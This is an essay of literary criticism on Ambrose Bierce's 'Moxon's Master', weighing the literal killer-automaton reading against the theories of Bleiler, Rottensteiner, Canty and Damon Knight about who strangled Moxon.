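This loss of confidence is odd given his remarks about Moxon's ideas. Early in the story he recalls taking Moxon's belief in thinking machines as a sign of a damaged mind, and adds that "perhaps I should think differently about it now", since he was young then and ignorance is one of the blessings of youth. He says that Moxon's convictions seemed odd and rather humorous "at that time", and that the faith was "then new to me", as if it had since become familiar. If he has come to believe that machines think, he should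 find a murderous automaton easier to believe in.

The narrator may now accept thinking machines in general but suspect that this one had a man inside. Another explanation is that age has made him less sure of everything. As a young man he was certain first that Moxon's theory was a sign of a disturbed mind, then, for an hour, that it was a revelation, and three days later that he had witnessed a murder. The second explanation fits his wording better, because he is also tentative about the theory, saying only that "perhaps" he would think differently.

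## Who or what killed Moxon: the competing readings

If the narrator was wrong about the automaton, someone was probably inside it, and the story has few characters who could have been. Between 1985 and 1997 three critics argued over who it was, mostly in the notes and letters of the journal *Science Fiction Studies*. Everett F. Bleiler thought it was a mistress whom Moxon was hiding, and Franz Rottensteiner thought it was the workman, Haley. Daniel Canty agreed that Haley was inside but thought he had killed nobody.

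### A real automaton

On the literal reading, events happened much as the narrator describes them. Moxon, probably with Haley's help, had built a real chess-playing machine, which scratched him during the first disturbance and strangled him after losing the game. Lightning then set fire to the house.

The whirring, the painted face and the iron hands fit this account well. On this reading, Moxon's first explanation of the scratches, that a machine lost its temper, is true, since metal fingers can scratch as well as nails can. The reading does require a machine far beyond anything engineers could build in 1899. Readers ordinarily accept this in a collection of supernatural tales, though it would be a serious fault in a detective story.

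Most reference works take the automaton to be real. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story an "early Robot tale", and Library of America's *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)* introduces it by referring to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Rottensteiner, Bleiler thought critics had neglected the story because they took it for a simple tale about a robot.

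To justify looking beyond the literal reading, Bleiler quoted the Bierce scholar M. E. Grenander, who had observed that the terror of Bierce's characters typically rests on a mistaken idea of what is happening to them. In "An Occurrence at Owl Creek Bridge", for example, a man imagines a whole escape while he hangs. But the literal reading also involves such a mistake. The narrator assumes that Moxon is lying about an angry machine and jokes about its nails and gloves, when in fact the machine is real and dangerous.

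### Bleiler's mistress

In "Who Was 'Moxon's Master'?" (*Extrapolation*, 1985), Bleiler argued that the automaton was a sham like the Turk and that Moxon's mistress worked it. In his reading, she scratched Moxon during the first disturbance. When the lovers quarrelled again at the end of the evening, she strangled him with the figure's powerful mechanical hands. The narrator, who was drunk, believed he had seen a machine commit murder.

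Much of Bleiler's evidence consisted of double meanings. In a passage that Rottensteiner quotes, he called Moxon's talk about plants "frankly sexual imagery" and wondered whether the crystals meant that the woman was pregnant. Canty reports that Bleiler also took the machine with "nothing to act upon" as a reference to interrupted sex. In Bleiler's reading, the gloves alluded to etiquette manuals that told women to keep their gloves on in front of strangers. Bierce was capable of all these jokes, but a reader would notice most of them only after accepting that there was a woman, so they are poor evidence that she exists.

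The scratches are better evidence, and the two men argued about them. In his 1988 reply, Bleiler argued that Americans at the turn of the century assumed that men punched, while women scratched or pulled hair. Rottensteiner did not dispute the convention, but he thought Bierce so plainly wants readers to suspect the woman that she must be a red herring. He added that the evidence for an automaton was stronger than the evidence for a woman, so anyone who dismissed the automaton had even less reason to believe in her.

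Rottensteiner was right that the woman is no subtle discovery, since the narrator himself jokes about her gloves. But an obvious clue can still be true, and even if one trail is false, the other may not be. The scratches are weak evidence mainly because they don't identify the attacker's sex. If the person in the machine-shop was already wearing the figure's metal hands, a man would have left the same marks.

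The figure's size supports Bleiler's theory. It seems to be no more than five feet tall, and a small woman would fit inside it more easily than most men. But Moxon doesn't know anyone is watching when the narrator comes back, so it is odd for his mistress to sit opposite him in a fez, moving chessmen with slow mechanical gestures. Perhaps they were rehearsing for a public exhibition, but then the theory requires a rehearsal as well as a love affair, on the same evening as a fight that had drawn blood.

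Bleiler's theory that a woman in costume killed Moxon does not depend heavily on the narrator being drunk. Bleiler supported the claim of drunkenness by connecting the narrator's raptures with the "anaesthetic revelation", a name for the sense of ultimate truth that some people reported after breathing ether or nitrous oxide. But a good costume seen from behind by the light of one candle could have deceived a sober man too.

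Haley's behavior is harder to explain. Bleiler thought that Haley had witnessed the killing and was shielding a third party, which would explain his caution in the hospital. Rottensteiner asked why Haley would protect a woman who had killed his employer and cost him his job, when his silence would make him an accessory to murder. Canty remarks that Bleiler could logically have made her Haley's lover, but did not. That would give Haley a motive for shielding her, but it would require a second secret affair involving a woman whom nobody in the story sees.

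### Rottensteiner's Haley

Rottensteiner agreed with Bleiler that the automaton was a sham, calling his argument "wholly convincing", and proposed that Haley was inside it. He suggested that Moxon and Haley were lovers and that Moxon's lecture was a disguised attempt to seduce his visitor. In this reading, Haley, left alone in the machine-shop and perhaps listening at the door, grew jealous and eventually strangled Moxon. He then burned the house to destroy the evidence, rescued the narrator, and visited him in the hospital to find out how much he knew.

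On this reading, the narrator is also in love, without realising it. Rottensteiner interprets the narrator's conversion on the road as the exhilaration of a man who has just fallen in love, and takes the phrase "my master and guide" as the closest Bierce could come to a declaration in print. He also hears jealousy in the question "Moxon, whom have you in there?", which Bleiler had thought so rude that the narrator must have been drinking. But the narrator explains that he asks because he does not want to leave his friend in an isolated house with someone who may mean him harm.

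Rottensteiner's interpretation of the lecture has a similar weakness. He finds a progression in Moxon's examples from heterosexual love towards love between men or no sex at all, and he thinks the soldiers in formation suggest homosexuality. But Moxon moves on from plants because the narrator asks whether minerals can think, and he mentions the soldiers with geese and snowflakes as examples of things that form patterns.

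Bleiler objected that Bierce would have been "violently hostile" to homosexuality and that his Civil War fiction contains no hint of it. Rottensteiner declined to guess at Bierce's feelings and said only that Bierce was worldly enough to play with the subject. Bierce's likely prejudice does not rule the theory out, because a hostile writer could have made a homosexual character a killer, but his worldliness is not evidence that he did.

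Bleiler's strongest objection concerned the rescue. He asked whether a man who had just committed murder in a frenzy would save the only witness and then wait at his bedside to be accused. He also found it hard to reconcile the attacker's maniacal rage with the quiet man in the hospital. Rottensteiner replied that otherwise normal people commit most murders of passion. In his first note, he had suggested that Haley might not have wanted a second death on his conscience, and that jealous people usually attack the person they love rather than the rival.

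He now added that Haley needed the narrator alive. If both men had died and the police had suspected foul play, Haley would have been the obvious suspect. A neutral witness who swore that a machine had killed Moxon would protect Haley, and would sound more credible than the man who had built the machine.

This is ingenious, but it makes Haley take a great risk. A body in a house that burned during a thunderstorm does not look like murder. Only the narrator can say it was murder, so by saving him Haley creates the suspicion that the narrator is supposed to protect him from. Haley also couldn't be sure that an unconscious man would wake up believing in the machine. If Haley was innocent of the killing, ordinary decency is enough to explain the rescue.

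The arson is also hard to explain, because Rottensteiner denied that there was any lightning. When the white flash comes, the attacker has both hands on Moxon's throat and can hardly be lighting a fire. Rottensteiner could have accepted that lightning flashed outside and still supposed that Haley set the fire afterwards. That would be consistent with the story, though nothing in it suggests this.

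In a footnote, Rottensteiner offered a version without the love story, in which Haley is Moxon's pupil and fears that Moxon will turn to a new one. He preferred the love story because he thought it gave the tale more depth. The footnote's version is easier to support, because the narrator really is a prospective pupil. He jokingly calls Moxon his "instructor" and then comes back in earnest to learn from him. That Haley is a pupil is still guesswork, since the story describes him as a metalworker whom Moxon trusts and never as a student of his ideas.

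### Canty's hoax

Canty proposed that nobody meant to kill Moxon. In his version, Moxon plans the evening to convert the narrator. He sends him away with a haunting phrase about consciousness and rhythm, leaves a window lit and the doors unlocked, and waits for him to return. Haley, inside the figure, plays a sham game and then pretends to strangle his employer, to show that machines share even the worst human passions. At that moment lightning strikes, and either it or the fire kills Moxon. Haley climbs out of the figure and saves the narrator. The earlier scuffle, in this reading, was Haley objecting to the plan.

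The narrator briefly suspects a trick of this kind while he watches the game. Canty's theory, unlike Bleiler's and Rottensteiner's, gives the players an audience. It explains why the figure's movements look theatrical and why Moxon hardly glances at the board. A faked game would be safe in front of a visitor who knew little chess. The theory also gives Haley good reasons to be in the house, rescue the narrator and say as little as possible afterwards.

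But the plan depends on the narrator's return, which Moxon could not have expected. The narrator leaves with a sneer, in heavy rain, and turns back only because of a sudden conversion on the road. If Moxon wanted to show him the automaton, he could have opened the machine-shop door while the narrator was still sitting by the fire.

Bleiler answered Canty in *Remastering Moxon* (1997). He pointed out that Moxon's eyes are protruding when the flash comes, and asked whether anyone can do that at will, adding, "I can't." He also asked what use there was in acting out a strangling in a dark room. This second objection is weaker, because the narrator sees the lunge and the grip by candlelight, and darkness after that would help two men fake a struggle. But they would have no reason to fake a dying man's face where nobody could see it, so the bulging eyes are strong evidence that someone or something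 was really strangling Moxon.

Bleiler also complained about Canty's accuracy, with good reason. Canty dresses the automaton in a turban, makes Haley a blacksmith and has the narrator leave the house in a rage. In both the Standard Ebooks text and the *Collected Works* text that Bleiler used, the figure wears a fez, Haley is "a skilled metal worker" and the narrator leaves with a joke. These mistakes barely affect the theory. A more important one is that Canty counts Haley's "haggard look" among the things his theory explains, when Haley has no such look in the story. Canty's summary also has the candle fall before the strangling begins, although the narrator sees the hands close on Moxon's throat while the candle is still burning.

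Canty had said that the mistress might be jealous of the narrator. In his complaint, Bleiler also denied having hinted at this. He imagined her as merely impatient, listening to Moxon's "spiel" and wishing the young man would go home.

Canty also reads the lightning as a judgement, with God destroying Moxon for treating creation as an enormous machine. On this reading, Bierce sides with "God and Man" against the machine. This is hard to believe of Bierce, who mocked religion throughout *The Devil's Dictionary*. The hoax reading does not depend on divine judgement, since lightning can ruin a practical joke without any moral purpose.

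### Comparing the theories

| Reading | What it explains | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | The whirring, the painted face, the iron hands and Moxon's remark about a machine's temper | A chess machine far beyond the engineering of 1899 |
| Bleiler: a mistress | The scratches, the figure's small size and Haley's caution | A woman nobody sees, a reason for her to play in costume, her escape, and Haley's motive for protecting her |
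| Rottensteiner: Haley as murderer | Haley's presence at the fire and his interest in what the narrator knows | A love affair or a rivalry between pupils, a reason for Haley to play in costume, and arson |
| Canty: a hoax | The theatrical game, the unlocked doors and Haley's rescue of the narrator | A plan that relies on the narrator's return, and a faked strangling with bulging eyes |

Rottensteiner appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. His explanation required only Moxon, Haley and the narrator, while Bleiler's also required a woman and alcohol. Bleiler replied that Occam had warned against adding unnecessary entities but had not taught that the simplest explanation is automatically the best. He preferred the Greek maxim that a theory should "save the appearances", or account for what people observe.

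Rottensteiner is more convincing about the woman, because Haley is at least in the story. But his reading also assumes a secret affair and an act of arson, even though it adds no characters. The literal reading needs only the same three people, and its large assumption, a thinking machine, is what Moxon has been talking about all evening.

They also disagreed about coincidence. Rottensteiner thought it too convenient that Haley should appear in a storm just in time to save the narrator, whereas if Haley was the murderer, he would have been there all along. Bleiler answered that literature is full of such accidents, such as Hamlet happening upon Ophelia's funeral. He could have answered instead that Haley might have been there all along without killing anyone, since Haley worked for Moxon and could enter the machine-shop, and the narrator saw little of the room beyond the candle. Rottensteiner's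 version has a coincidence too, because the narrator walks in just as the game is ending.

The best case for a human killer may combine two of the theories. Haley could have put on the figure for a demonstration, as Canty supposes, and then actually strangled Moxon. That would explain both the theatrical chess and Moxon's bulging eyes. But the story gives Haley no motive, and he would have been safer leaving the witness in the fire.

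Bleiler was more cautious than Rottensteiner about how much anyone could prove. He said he was not certain how to interpret every part of the story and compared its openness to that of Henry James's "The Turn of the Screw". Rottensteiner promised a solution with "no loose ends". In his second contribution, he conceded that the fire makes the ambiguity impossible to resolve but still concluded that Haley "must be the murderer".

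### Who is the master?

The title seems to identify the killer, and the machine is the most natural candidate for Moxon's master. Moxon's own retort early in the story implies that a machine can control a man. Bleiler objected that the automaton never masters Moxon, who subdues it during the first disturbance and beats it at chess, and that killing a man is not the same as mastering him. This takes the word too strictly. An inventor who dies in the grip of his own invention has plainly lost control of it, and the title makes good sense as a grim joke about that.

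Bleiler's own solution was that the master is a mistress. He explained that a man who takes a mistress is taking a master, and he composed a mock entry for *The Devil's Dictionary*: "Mistress. A master." The joke sounds like Bierce, but it assumes there is a mistress, so it isn't evidence that there was one.

Rottensteiner took the master to be Haley, a master craftsman whom Moxon employed. He thought that Bierce had hidden the solution in full view, like the stolen letter in Poe's "The Purloined Letter". Bleiler called this use of "master" unidiomatic and said that a purist like Bierce would never have written it. He was right about the English, since "Moxon's master" would ordinarily mean someone set over Moxon, and Bierce was strict enough about usage to publish a guide to it, *Write It Right*, in 1909. Rottensteiner's reading is more natural in German, where *Meister* is the everyday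 word for a qualified craftsman. The book database BookBrainz lists one German translation as *Moxons Meister* and another as *Moxons Herr*, which suggests a lord or owner instead.

Rottensteiner also says that Bierce mentions the word "master" frequently. Outside the title, the collected text contains it once, when the narrator calls Moxon his "master and guide". Moxon can't be the master in the title, who is master *of* Moxon, but the phrase may well prepare the reader for the title. The narrator has just acknowledged Moxon as his master when he opens the door and finds Moxon facing an opponent who is about to overpower him.

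None of the contributors to *Science Fiction Studies* mentions that the story first appeared as "A Night at Moxon's". Rottensteiner and Canty may not have known, since both date the story to 1909, ten years too late. The earlier title weakens any claim that "master" was the key to the story from the start, but Bierce could still have had a hidden killer in mind in 1899. He could have chosen the new title later to point to a killer already in the story, or because it was more striking.

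### Damon Knight's dentist

The science fiction writer Damon Knight, who had reprinted the story in one of his anthologies, proposed his own solution. Library of America quotes him praising Bierce's "ingenuity in creating puzzles for unborn scholars" and then naming Moxon's brother's dentist as the murderer. Bierce never mentions the brother, which Knight found sinister, or the dentist. Dentists of the period used ether and chloroform, which Knight said were both inflammable, so he called the case "open and shut".

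The parody is hardest on Bleiler, who inferred the alcohol, which the story never mentions, and blamed the murder on a woman nobody sees. It is less fair to the case against Haley, who appears in the story, was evidently at the fire and behaves strangely in the hospital.

In a note on the story, Library of America judges that the alternative theories "have not gained much traction" since the 1990s. That fairly describes the story's reputation, although a theory can be neglected for reasons unrelated to its merits. Library of America also lists "a jealous mistress" among the suspects, two decades after Bleiler protested that he had never described her as jealous of the narrator.
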